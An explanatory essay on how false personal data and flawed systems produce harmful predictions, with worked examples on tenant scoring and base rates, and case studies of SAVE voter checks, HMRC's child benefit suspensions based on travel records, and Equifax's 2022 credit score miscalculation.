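# Misuse of predictions built on incorrect personal data: the harm to third parties and who is responsible

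## How false data about a person turns into a harmful prediction

Banks, employers, landlords, courts and government agencies use predictions to make decisions about people. A prediction is an estimate, produced by a model, formula or matching rule, of something not directly known about a person's past, present or future. A credit score estimates whether a borrower will repay, and a citizenship check estimates whether a registered voter is currently a foreigner. Both rely on recorded information about the person. If some of that information is false, the prediction can be wrong even when the model works as intended, and the person may lose a loan or a benefit because of something that never happened. Software that only compares two lists can cause this as easily as a large machine-learning model can.

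### One record, from source to decision

An invented tenant, Mara Lind, has paid her rent on time for four years. In March her landlord's bookkeeper records one of her payments under the flat next door, so the ledger shows her a month in arrears. The landlord sends its ledgers to a company that sells tenant scores. In June Lind applies for a new flat. The letting agent buys her score, sees that it is "high risk" and turns her down. Her brother, who was going to share the flat, has to look elsewhere too.

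Lind is the person scored, because her data go into the system and the prediction is about her. The landlord, who provides the facts, is the data supplier. The scoring company, which builds or sells the score, is the provider, and the letting agent, who acts on the score, is the user. Lind and her brother are both third parties, because they were harmed and neither supplied nor used the system. One body can hold several roles. For example, a tax office that runs its own model on its own records is data supplier, provider and user.

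The European Union's AI Act uses similar roles. *Article 3*, published by the European Commission, defines a provider as a body that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. It defines a "deployer" as a body that uses the system "under its authority". The term "operator" covers providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. A landlord whose inaccurate ledger was the source of the false data is none of these.

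*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a model computes R(X) = E[Y | X], the average outcome Y among people whose recorded facts are X. Here Y is missed rent. A common next step is to label everyone whose score is above a threshold t as high risk. Suppose the scoring company's model gives 6% for tenants with a clean ledger and 31% for tenants with recent arrears, and the threshold is 20%. Lind's true facts would have produced a score of 6%, but the false ledger produced 31%, which is above the threshold. Both averages may be correct for their groups, but Lind does not belong to the group with recent arrears.

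More generally, if x is the true facts and x′ the recorded ones, the error turns an acceptable applicant into a high-risk one when R(x) ≤ t < R(x′). Many false entries, such as one that moves a score from 6% to 9%, therefore don't change this decision, but a small error near the threshold can keep someone from getting a home. The agent also sees only the two-word label, not the 31% score or the ledger behind it.

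The agent did not have to let the prediction settle the decision and could have asked Lind for her bank statements. *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, describes many outputs as a "statistically informed guess" and tells organisations to record them as guesses, with a note of where the data came from. The guidance has been under review since a new data law passed in June 2025. If the agent files Lind as a bad payer without marking this as a guess, and shares that file, the next reader sees the guess presented as a fact.

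### How an input goes wrong

An input error occurs when a model receives personal data that is false, incomplete, out of date or wrongly computed. Bookkeeping mistakes are only one kind of input error.

| Input error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong-person match | A conviction lands on the file of a man who shares the offender's name and birth date. |
| Missing or stale record | A database still lists a naturalised citizen as a foreigner. |
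| Wrongly computed attribute | A program reads the dates of two late payments correctly and counts each one twice. |
| Estimate entered as fact | A data broker works out a house price from the tax paid and files it as the sale price. |
| Clerical slip | A clerk types $271,000 for $217,000. |
| Deliberate falsehood | A former partner reports a move that never took place. |

Several kinds of error turn up together in ordinary commercial data. *Hidden Errors in Big Data* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) compares house sales from two large American data brokers, ATTOM and Cotality, with the official records of Cook County, Illinois, for 2018 to 2021. In 1–2% of the matched sales, the broker's price was off by more than 5%, typically by hundreds of thousands of dollars. About half of ATTOM's wrong prices were two-thirds of the true price, a pattern that typing mistakes would not produce. One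 of the brokers confirmed that where a county record gives no price, it may calculate one from the local transfer tax. Cook County has 75 municipalities that set their own rates, and using the wrong rate, or mistaking the buyer's share of the tax for the seller's, would give an exact multiple of the real price. The paper also reports dropped and transposed digits, missing sales, and prices that a broker had apparently never updated after a correction.

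Errors in these housing records can affect people because both brokers offer valuation models that counties can use to assess property tax. The errors were hard to see from outside because the brokers' prices, taken together, looked much like the county's. Most of the wrong prices were not outliers, so a filter for extreme values would have missed them. Data with a 1% error rate can look good to an analyst, but the accuracy of the other 99% doesn't help the owner of a mispriced house.

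Error figures are much worse for some records about people. *The problem with criminal records* (Lageson and Stewart, 2024) compared private background reports on 101 people with official state reports. It found at least one false-positive error for 60% of participants on checks that federal law regulates and for 50% on unregulated checks, so the regulated checks were not visibly more accurate for this group. In a statement quoted by the trade publication HR Dive, Stewart attributed part of the problem to matching records by name and birth date instead of a unique identifier such as a fingerprint. The sample was small and came only from New Jersey, and the percentages measure how many people had any error, not how many entries were wrong.

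A model can also make a wrong prediction from correct data. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives an example in which all the data is true: 80% of the people in a postal code pay their bills late, so a company refuses loans to everyone there, including the 20% who pay on time. Face-recognition software that picks the wrong face also makes this kind of error, as in the Florida arrest described in CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026).

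The difference determines whether a correction can help. Lind gets the right score once the landlord fixes the ledger, but the punctual payer in the bad postal code has no false record to fix. For this reason, the ICO distinguishes "accuracy", which is whether personal data are true, from "statistical accuracy", which is how often a system guesses right. A system can have high statistical accuracy even when one person's file is wrong. The AI Act likewise defines training data, which are used to fit the model, separately from input data, from which the system produces an output. False training data can distort the estimates for everyone the model scores, whereas a false input directly affects the person whose file contains it.

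### Two senses of misuse

A false entry that nobody acts on harms nobody. The harm comes with use, and "misuse" can mean two quite different things.

One form of misuse is acting on an output in ways the data can't support. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, defined misuse of automation as over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor the machine badly or make biased decisions. The AI Act has a related concept, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably predictable human behaviour. A company that sells tenant scores can expect a busy agent to read "high risk" as "reject", regardless of the instructions.

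The American system SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) shows how false data can turn into a harmful prediction in government. Officials long used it to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security linked it to Social Security records and encouraged states to run their entire voter rolls through it, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). A SAVE flag is a reason to ask a voter for proof of citizenship, but in Missouri the secretary of state's office told clerks to bar flagged voters temporarily before anyone had verified the flags. When reporters asked whether that was a problem, Secretary of State Denny Hoskins called it a "good point", The Texas Tribune reported. The same flags also go to Homeland Security for possible criminal investigation, a use that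 calls for even greater accuracy.

Misuse in the other sense means feeding a system data known to be false, or using such data. A landlord might invent arrears to punish a tenant who complained about damp. The scoring company also commits this kind of misuse if it confirms that Lind's payment went to the wrong flat but keeps selling the old score. A user can also learn partway through that the data is false. An agent who trusts the score too much is careless, but citing the arrears after seeing Lind's receipts is misuse. The ICO asks organisations to record when it becomes clear that an inference rested on inaccurate data. Anyone who later reads that note in the file could not easily claim they didn't know.

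### Why most flags can be wrong

Over-reliance is especially dangerous when the predicted event is rare. Suppose a benefit is only for residents, and an agency looks for people who have left the country, as Britain's tax authority did with travel records and child benefit. In this example, which uses invented numbers, 1% of 1,000,000 people have moved abroad. The agency's records correctly flag 90% of those who moved, but also wrongly flag 2% of those who stayed.

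| | Moved abroad | Still resident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flags from the records | 9,000 | 19,800 | 28,800 |
| Flags left after a second check | 8,550 | 1,980 | 10,530 |

The records produce 9,000 true flags and 19,800 false ones, so only 31% of flags are correct, a share statisticians call the precision. It follows from the proportion p of people who have moved, the proportion d of movers whom the records detect, and the proportion f of residents whom they wrongly flag.

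precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

With the same records, precision would be 83% if 10% of the population had moved, but 4% if only one person in a thousand had. Precision differs across the three cases only because the share of people who moved differs. In the original example, the 2% error rate produces many false positives because it applies to a group 99 times as large as the group the agency is looking for.

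The problem does not show up in overall accuracy. The records classify 979,200 of the million people correctly, or 97.9%. An official who ignored the records and assumed that nobody had moved would be correct for 99% of them. The ICO warns about this with the example of an inbox in which 90% of emails are spam. A filter that labels every email as spam would be 90% accurate but useless.

A second check can make the flags much more accurate. Suppose it removes 90% of the false flags and, by mistake, 5% of the true ones. That leaves 1,980 false and 8,550 true flags, and precision rises to 81%. The agency loses 450 real cases but avoids wrongly accusing 17,820 people. Nearly one in five of the remaining flags is still false, so even the checked list is a better reason to question the family than to stop their payments.

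The second check has to bring new information, though, because consulting another database that copied the same mistakes would remove almost no errors. Smith and colleagues found that their two brokers both got the price wrong on 1,512 sales, roughly three-quarters of each broker's errors, and gave the same wrong price for 99.8% of those sales. The American competition regulator had ordered one of these brokers to share data with the other, which may explain much of the overlap. Brokers also commonly sell data to one another, and their customers rarely hear of it, so an official who checks one source against another may unknowingly be comparing two copies of the same error.

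SAVE flags so few voters that even a low error rate could account for much of its list. Its defenders at the Supreme Court said that it had verified more than 65 million voters in 26 states since May 2025 and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, NPR reported. That is about one voter in 2,300. If the system wrongly flagged one citizen in 5,000, about 13,000 of those flags, or 45%, would be errors. Nobody has published the actual error rate for those figures. In Travis County, Texas, which received 97 flagged names, the state had already verified the citizenship of 65 of them, according to The Washington Times (2026), so at most a third of the flags could have been right. The result from one county can't be generalized to all 26 states. A federal judge blocked the system in June 2026 on privacy grounds, but in September the Supreme Court allowed it to resume for the time being.

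### Why the error surfaces late

Lind is best placed to correct the record, because she has the bank statement and could have spotted the false arrears in a minute. But she has never seen the ledger and does not know that the scoring company exists. The first sign she gets is a refusal, perhaps with no reason given.

Eligible voters have also had their registrations questioned or cancelled. Election officials in Dallas gave no explanation when they cancelled the registration of Domingo Garcia, a 68-year-old lawyer who had voted for 50 years. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) he suspected that their records listed him as dead. Another eligible Texas voter, a college administrator named Nel, learned from a notice that his citizenship was in doubt, according to NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025). The voter then has to prove eligibility, and someone who misses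 the notice can lose their registration without knowing it had been questioned.

Secrecy lengthens the delay. Organisations have a legitimate reason for secrecy, because people who know how a system decides can game it. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) counts gaming as a loss in the quality of decisions, but counts error correction by the person concerned as a gain. An agency that hides everything to prevent gaming also prevents people from correcting errors. It could keep its threshold secret and still show people the facts it holds about them, which would have been enough for Lind.

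The user of the prediction, meanwhile, has little reason to look for errors. A letting agent who turns Lind away rents the flat to somebody else and never discovers that she would have paid. Lu (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, argues more generally that victims do not know of such harms and companies lack incentives to fix them. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that American stock-market rules require, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Companies that only used a system had warned of the relevant kind of risk beforehand in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that provided one. These filings exist to inform investors, so an omission does not prove that a company was unaware of the harm. The omissions fit a simpler explanation, that companies attend to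 harm to outsiders once it costs them money.

The invented benefits agency can even have a financial incentive not to check its flags. If the benefit is £100 a month and checking a flag costs £20, checking all 28,800 flags costs £576,000. Stopping every flagged payment without checking withholds £1.98 million a month from people who are entitled to it, and that money looks like a saving in the agency's accounts until they complain.

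## Child benefit stopped on faulty travel records in Britain

In the autumn of 2025, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, suspended child benefit for 23,794 families because airline records suggested that they had moved abroad. It asked them to prove that they lived in Britain only after it had stopped the payments. About six in ten of the families were entitled to the money.

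Around 6.9 million families receive child benefit, at £27.05 a week for a first child and £17.90 for each further one. The claimant normally has to live in the United Kingdom. HMRC checks this when a family first claims but may have no further contact with them until the child turns 16, so a parent who emigrates without reporting it can keep receiving the benefit for years. HMRC originally estimated the loss from such cases at £10 million to £30 million a year, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament. All fraud and error in child benefit came to about £270 million, or 2% of spending on the benefit.

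### What the passenger data record

In 2021 HMRC began talks with the Home Office, the interior ministry, about using travel data to find these families. The Home Office holds Advance Passenger Information, the details that airlines, ferry companies and Channel Tunnel operators must submit before an international journey. HMRC supplied claimants' names, dates of birth, National Insurance numbers and addresses. The Home Office searched the passenger data for them and told HMRC which claimants appeared to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. Each match was in effect a prediction that the claimant no longer lived in Britain.

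Because the details arrive before departure, they record an intention to travel. A passenger who misses the flight or cancels at the last minute can still appear to have left. Britain does not collect border control data on people leaving, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems do not hold data on people arriving. HMRC therefore had no independent record of the departure or return.

Some of the recorded journeys never took place. *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*, an article on the Belfast investigative news site The Detail, describes a family who missed a flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Other parents had booked business trips and then changed their plans without cancelling the outward flight. In each case the data showed a departure with no return, as it would if the person had emigrated.

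Other families did travel but came home by a route the data did not cover. Someone who flies out of Belfast may fly back to Dublin and drive north across an open land border. The match also used only flights, so a parent who flew to France and took the ferry home could appear never to have returned. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, conceded in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that Dublin airport is "very convenient" for people in Northern Ireland. He thought that HMRC's trial of the system had included only about 140 cases from there, perhaps too few for the problem to show. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), later reported that in the full exercise, 744 of the 826 claimants in Northern Ireland who received an enquiry (90%) were eligible.

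Records of ordinary return flights could also be missing. In The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*, a father describes flying out of Heathrow and back two years earlier. HMRC wrote to him that it had no record of his return. He said he worked at Tesco, "the kind of job that you can't really do working from Austria". The National Audit Office lists incorrect travel records, and records attributed to the wrong person, among the anomalies in the data. Whatever the error was in his case, HMRC probably already held better evidence, because employers report their staff's wages to it.

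### How the pilot became the rollout

HMRC had used that evidence in a pilot between March and December 2024. It sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got back 4,262 matches. It removed 79 for reasons such as the claimant's death. Experienced staff then checked the rest in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax from wages, and removed 527 more who showed signs of a continuing British job during or after the apparent absence. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 and found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit enquiries.

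Even in the pilot, HMRC stopped payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, so 1,411 eligible claimants temporarily lost their benefit. HMRC took the 61% as support for suspending immediately, though it could also have taken it as a warning, because nearly four in ten suspensions had fallen on people who were entitled to the benefit. HMRC estimated a return of £14 for every £1 spent, and the government funded a much larger exercise.

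That rollout began in August 2025 and differed from the pilot in three ways.

| Step | Pilot, 2024 | Rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Period searched for absences | Previous 12 months | Previous five years |
| Payroll check | Before the enquiry | At the end of the enquiry |
| Payments | Stop when the enquiry opens | Stop when the enquiry opens |
| Questions for a claimant who had travelled to Europe | 14 | 73 |
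| Enquiries | 3,656 | 23,794 |

HMRC moved the payroll check mainly because of staffing. It had planned to use staff from its tax credits work who knew how to investigate claims, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Payroll records take some judgement to interpret because there may be gaps in the wages, the payments may be a pension, the employer may operate abroad, and a company director can draw a British salary from anywhere. HMRC decided that this was too complicated for inexperienced staff to do at the start of an enquiry. Moving the check to the end meant that it came too late to prevent any suspensions.

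HMRC told the auditors that it had not planned the longer search period. It noticed only after the rollout had begun that the Home Office data now went back five years. The proportion of claimants who matched was about the same as in the pilot, so it did not reveal the change. Longer searches bring up older trips, such as the Heathrow father's, and can produce flags that make no sense. Some of the flagged claims were for children born after the parent's supposed absence.

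HMRC had a better reason for lengthening the letter. Some people who move to Europe keep their right to child benefit under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, and the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to identify them. It sent the resulting 14-page letter to everyone whose journey was to a country in the European Economic Area, whatever their nationality, including people who had only been on holiday. HMRC asked about the nationality, jobs and residence of the claimant and their partner, and requested travel tickets, three months of bank statements, and letters from the child's school and the family doctor. It had not tested the form on claimants. HMRC believes most of the families received this version but could not extract the number from its records.

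Claimants had a month to reply, and HMRC ended the benefit of those who didn't. As in Australia's Robodebt scheme, claimants had to disprove the government's inference. The family whose child fell ill at the airport had to do so by producing a return ticket, though they had never made the trip.

HMRC started with 200 to 400 enquiries a week and increased the number sharply from the middle of September. It realised something was wrong around the middle of October, when claimants' calls were mounting and the press and MPs had begun to ask questions. It still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, the most of any week, and stopped at the end of the month. Complaints about child benefit as a whole, one of the measures it could have watched, had not risen. An MP later asked why HMRC had not found the problem sooner, since its data protection assessment had promised weekly meetings to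 identify issues. The question and a minister's reply are in Tomlinson (2026), *Child Benefit*.

### How many families were eligible

By April 2026 HMRC had finished almost all the enquiries. The National Audit Office compared their outcomes with the pilot's, counting every match HMRC had investigated, including those the payroll check removed.

| Outcome | Pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
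| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Payroll check showed a British job | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| All matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |

Together, the eligible families and those with a British job made up 59% of the matches in the rollout (14,156), compared with 46% in the pilot. The 527 people whom the payroll check cleared in the pilot never lost a payment, but the 5,327 in the rollout had already lost theirs when HMRC brought back a simplified check at the end of October.

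Moving the check should not by itself have reduced the share of ineligible claimants from 54% to 38%, because both percentages include the people it removed. HMRC attributes the fall to an emergency measure that autumn, which let claimants confirm by telephone that they lived in Britain without sending documents. The auditors agree that this probably lowered the standard of proof, and HMRC says the simplified payroll check also gave claimants the benefit of the doubt. Some of the 59% may therefore have been ineligible. The longer search period may also have contributed, but nobody has published figures that separate these causes.

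The 38% is uncertain too, because it includes people who never answered. In January 2026 Marks told the Treasury Committee that customers in the open cases had not responded to calls or letters and were "deemed to have left the country". HMRC's corrected figures show that the number of ineligible claimants rose from only about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February, so HMRC probably decided many of these cases on the lack of a reply. Someone who had moved house within Britain would be as unlikely to reply to a letter sent to their old address as most people who had emigrated. By 27 July, after claimants had asked for reconsideration, the number had fallen to 9,300.

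Newspapers and officials have given very different totals for the eligible families.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Over 8,000 | Claimants whom HMRC found eligible after an enquiry, without those whom the payroll check cleared |
| 14,156 | Both groups together, at April 2026 |
| 14,400 | HMRC's own total of eligible claimants, at 27 July 2026 |
| About 15,000 | HMRC's uncorrected total for the end of November 2025 |
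| About 17,000 | HMRC's uncorrected total for the end of December 2025 |

The National Audit Office's press release gives the lowest number, over 8,000 genuine claimants whose payments were suspended without warning. This is consistent with the 8,829 in its report. But the 5,327 people with a British job were also genuine claimants who got no warning, so the combined total of 14,156 is the better count of the harm.

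The higher figures in the press were originally official ones. The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands* put the number at over 15,000 families, close to the 14,994 that a minister had reported for the end of November. Marks told MPs the figure was 17,048 at the end of December, and The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reported more than 17,000. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of the chief executive's letter to MPs, explains that HMRC then found it had been counting cases it had assessed for risk but never opened. The correct totals for those two dates were 10,800 and 12,800. The press figures were about 4,200 too high when they appeared, although the true number has since risen most of the way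 to 15,000.

HMRC presented the correction as good news because the scheme had caught more ineligible claimants than the interim figures suggested. The correction also raised the number of Northern Ireland families from 346 to about 800.

HMRC estimates that the 2025 rollout saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had assumed for the first year. The £60 million is before deducting the cost of running and repairing the scheme. It averages about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, or more than four years of benefit for one child, so it must include more than one year's payments for most families.

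By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. The average was £63, a little over two weeks' benefit for one child, and only about one eligible family in 280 received compensation. HMRC also paid the missed benefit in arrears, but that doesn't undo a month without the money. To get compensation on top of the arrears, claimants had to show financial loss or distress. HMRC cited the low total and the low number of complaints as signs of how claimants had fared. But parents who had just spent weeks collecting bank statements may not have wanted to fill in another claim, and HMRC could not say how long the average family had waited for its money.

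### Who could have stopped it

The Home Office supplied the data and ran the match. It had warned HMRC that travel records could not be used alone to decide where someone lived and were only a starting point for further enquiries. HMRC clearly understood this, because it designed the payroll check partly to make up for gaps in the data. After the pilot, HMRC did not have to tell the Home Office that it had moved the check.

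A cross-government board, chaired jointly by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, had to review the data sharing. It mainly considered whether the exchange was lawful, proportionate and secure, and its remit did not cover how a department treated people once it had the data. In May 2025, HMRC staff decided to move the payroll check. HMRC asked the board in June to let the scheme become routine, and final approval came in July. The board was judging results from a pilot that had this safeguard in its original place, but HMRC did not tell the board about the move because it regarded the change as an internal matter. The board told the auditors that it would expect to hear about major changes, and it now asks departments every year to declare any.

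HMRC operations staff, analysts and policy staff made the decision at a workshop, and HMRC said they had felt empowered to do so. The scheme had no Senior Responsible Owner, the civil service's term for the single official accountable for a project, and no committee responsible for approving the move from pilot to routine work. HMRC's internal auditors concluded in December 2025 that staff had taken key decisions at too low a level and without a formal risk assessment.

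HMRC expected in advance that the scheme would catch some eligible families and that they would face a "small additional administrational burden". The Detail reported that another advance assessment called the risk of such errors "remote" and "tolerable". These estimates look badly wrong for a parent who loses the benefit first and then has to answer 73 questions. The team running the scheme did not consult HMRC's customer experience specialists about the letters.

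HMRC was therefore mostly responsible for the failure, because it chose the rule, held payroll data that could have corrected the error, and stopped the payments. It has publicly accepted this and bore the cost of the repair. The claimants, like Lind, could correct the error only after it had hurt them.

### HMRC's defence and the case for using the data

HMRC at first defended the suspensions, saying in October 2025 that it was "confident that the majority have been suspended correctly" (quoted in Irish America, 2025) and that only 0.34% of claimants were affected. Most of the suspended claimants turned out to be eligible. By November Marks had apologised, and in January he told MPs that moving the payroll check had been the wrong judgement, made to streamline a growing operation.

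Marks also stressed in his November letter, which Beyond the Vote (2025) summarised, that no automated decision ends anyone's entitlement. HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, also made the decisions to suspend payments. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because an official who sees a travel record with no return and does not check the payroll has almost nothing to contradict it. A computer would probably have suspended much the same payments.

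HMRC argues more convincingly that without travel data it might have to ask all 6.9 million families to reconfirm their eligibility from time to time, which would inconvenience many more people. That is a good reason to send enquiries only to families who appear to have left the country, but it doesn't justify stopping their payments before they can reply, which HMRC no longer does.

It also acted fairly quickly once it understood the problem. Within two to four weeks it had brought back a payroll check, set up a dedicated telephone team and begun accepting confirmation by phone. It had cleared 76% of the families it eventually found eligible by mid-November, and 93% by the end of December.

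The National Audit Office wants HMRC to keep using such data. Its head, Gareth Davies, said HMRC "should not be discouraged from pursuing innovative ways" to reduce fraud and error, provided that it learns from this case. The figures give some support to that view. If HMRC had run the payroll check first in 2025 and removed the same 5,327 people, the remaining cases it has decided would have comprised 9,010 ineligible claimants and 8,829 eligible ones. About half of its enquiries would have been justified, a rate as good as that of its other child benefit work.

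By the same calculation, the payroll check would have spared 38% of the eligible families and left nearly 9,000 others to face an enquiry. PAYE does not cover self-employed or jobless parents. The true share spared might be somewhat higher, because some people with a British job had probably cleared themselves by phone before HMRC checked their payroll records. Tomlinson told Parliament in January that HMRC could not completely separate these people from those cleared by the payroll check. Still, many eligible families would have needed some other protection.

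### The redesigned scheme of 2026

HMRC restarted in March 2026 with that protection in place. It now writes to the family first and allows a month for a reply. It suspends the payments only if none comes, and the family then has another month before HMRC decides. A parent who answers the letter should not lose money, whether or not a payroll record exists.

HMRC again checks payroll records at the start, and the match with Home Office data now includes ferry and tunnel journeys. HMRC excludes Northern Ireland claimants who travelled to Ireland, and children born after the absence. The first form has 15 questions. People who were away for less than eight weeks, or never travelled, can sign a declaration, though they may still have to prove where they live. HMRC no longer asks for letters from schools and doctors, and since April claimants have been able to send their evidence online. HMRC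 began with 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how every case was handled.

By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible, according to Marks, compared with 39% in the 2025 rollout. This may not be the final rate. In 2025 eligible families answered first, and the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% in December to 41% in February. If the new cases follow the same pattern, the share will rise further.

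The Treasury Committee criticised HMRC's approach as cavalier in November 2025. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) notes that criticism and announces the committee's own inquiry, with evidence due by 3 July 2026. No report from that inquiry is known yet, nor is any ruling on the scheme by the ICO, the data protection regulator.

HMRC now expects to save less than the roughly £350 million over five years that it forecast from the pilot. To make up some of the difference, it is discussing with the Home Office whether to deliberately use a longer period for identifying people who have left, after one was used earlier by mistake. Marks promised that HMRC would not open an enquiry about an absence from before the family's claim began, or investigate anyone twice for the same absence.

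## Wrong credit scores from correct files at Equifax

For three weeks in the spring of 2022, Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, sold lenders miscalculated credit scores. More than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low. The error arose in a program that worked out how long ago events in borrowers' records had happened, before formulas turned those records into scores. Unlike HMRC's travel data, the records were not the source of the error, and nobody has found fault with the formulas.

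### From a late payment to a loan decision

Lenders report their customers' accounts to the bureau. Most American lenders contribute this data voluntarily, according to Equifax's annual report for 2025. The bureau puts the data in the consumer's credit file, which lists accounts, balances and late payments.

Before a scoring model can use a credit file, a program reduces the file to a fixed set of attributes, such as the age of the oldest account or the number of late payments in the past two years. The model weighs these attributes to produce a score, which the lender compares with its own cut-offs to decide whether to lend and at what rate.

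Lenders therefore both supply the data and use the scores. Equifax licenses scoring formulas from firms such as FICO and runs them on its own servers, so two companies can share the role of provider. FICO has no reason to look at an individual's file, and the lender may see only the score.

### A date that stopped moving

Many attributes depend on the current date. On 17 March 2022 Equifax changed the code on the server that calculates them, and until 8 April some scoring models measured time from a fixed date instead. The fullest account is the *Consent Order* (2025) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance. The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into a live system. A fixed date is useful in testing because the same file then gives the same result every day, but in a live system it makes the results wrong.

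If a late payment fell on day d and today is day T, the payment is T − d days old. A program stuck at an earlier day T₀ calculates its age as T₀ − d, which is too low by T − T₀ days. This error is the same for every event in every file and grows by one day each day. It changes a yes-or-no attribute only when it puts an event on the wrong side of a cutoff. For example, the answer to whether the late payment fell within the past w days is wrong when T₀ − d ≤ w < T − d.

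Dana Ruiz, an invented borrower, was late with a credit card payment on 10 February 2020 and applies for a car loan on 1 April 2022. The CFPB did not give the real fixed date, so the example assumes 1 January 2022. The scores and interest rates are also invented.

| | Current date | Fixed date |
|---|---|---|
| "Today" in the calculation | 1 April 2022 | 1 January 2022 |
| Age of the late payment | Almost 26 months | Almost 23 months |
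| Late payments in the past 24 months | 0 | 1 |
| Score | 665 | 640 |
| Rate, if the lender's cut-off is 660 | 7% | 9% |

On a five-year loan of $25,000, the higher rate costs Ruiz about $24 a month, or $1,400 in all. Her file has the right date for the late payment throughout. If the late payment had been in December 2019, it would have fallen outside the 24 months on either calculation, and that attribute would have been correct.

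The same fault can also raise a score. A payment missed in February 2022 falls after the program's "today", so a program that ignores future events would leave it out. The lender would underestimate the risk.

Equifax also sold some of the false attributes directly to customers, and the CFPB noted that other companies' scores may have been wrong as a result.

Only Equifax could have caught this error. Later in 2022, it compared the affected scores and attributes with what the corrected code would have produced, according to the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026). If Equifax had run a sample of files through the old and new code before 17 March, it would probably have found the fault in an afternoon. The CFPB ordered Equifax to review any system change that could materially affect consumers' files or reports, and to monitor the results afterwards.

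The date Equifax first noticed the error is less clear. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2024) put the discovery in March 2022, though it may have been giving the month in which the error began. If Equifax did know in March, the faulty code stayed in use for at least another week, and any scores it knowingly sold from that code would be deliberate misuse.

### How many scores were wrong

Equifax publicly confirmed the problem in August 2022 but played it down. Singhal (2022), in *Equifax provided inaccurate credit scores for millions of consumers seeking loans*, quoted the company as saying there was "no shift in the vast majority of scores". Four different counts of those affected have since appeared.

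| Count | Whom it covers |
|---|---|
| About 4 million | People whose score or attribute, as sent to a third party, differed at all from the correct one |
| Over 600,000 | People scored at least 10 points too low |
| Fewer than 300,000 | People whose score shifted by 25 points or more |
| 139,000 | People scored at least 25 points too low |

Equifax's figure of fewer than 300,000, which ConsumerAffairs repeated in 2026, seems hard to reconcile with the CFPB's 139,000, though both come from the company's own analysis. The most likely explanation is that Equifax counted scores that went up as "shifts" too. If there were close to 300,000 large shifts, as many as 160,000 people may have had scores at least 25 points too high. Equifax's figure also came from an initial analysis, which the company may have refined later.

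The class action settlement covers 4 million people. They include people whose scores moved by only one point, and even people with one wrong attribute whose scores didn't change. The settlement excludes people whose wrong scores or attributes never reached a third party, probably because of *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a 2021 Supreme Court ruling that restricts who can sue over a false file.

The 600,000 figure is the most useful one for judging the harm, but it is a count of wrong scores rather than wrong decisions. As with Lind's tenant score, a drop matters only if it crosses a cut-off. Equifax argues, reasonably, that lenders look at much more than a score. Mortgage lenders, for example, commonly buy scores from all three bureaus and use the middle one, so a mistake by one bureau may make little difference. The CFPB said only that "thousands of consumers" may have received worse terms.

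### What the law asks of each party

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) gives each body in the chain its own duties.

| Role | Main duty |
|---|---|
| Lender as data supplier | Not to report information it knows or has reason to believe is false; to investigate disputes |
| Credit bureau | To follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy"; to reinvestigate disputed items, normally within 30 days |
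| Lender as user | To tell the consumer when a report leads it to refuse credit or offer worse terms |

The act also covers reports used for jobs and housing, and job applicants have invoked it against Eightfold, a company that scores candidates for employers.

The bureau's duty is to follow reasonable procedures, so a false report does not by itself prove a violation. Equifax disputed in the class action that it had breached this duty. The CFPB found that Equifax's procedures for updating code were not reasonable, and that selling the resulting scores was also an unfair practice because consumers could not have avoided the harm.

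Equifax has stressed that the fault "did not impact any information in consumer credit reports" (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores*, 2026). This meant that the law's main remedy could not help borrowers, because it lets a consumer dispute an "item of information contained in a consumer's file", and the fault was not in the file. If Ruiz had disputed her late payment, Equifax would have asked the card company, which would have correctly confirmed the date. She would then have received a letter saying that the information was accurate.

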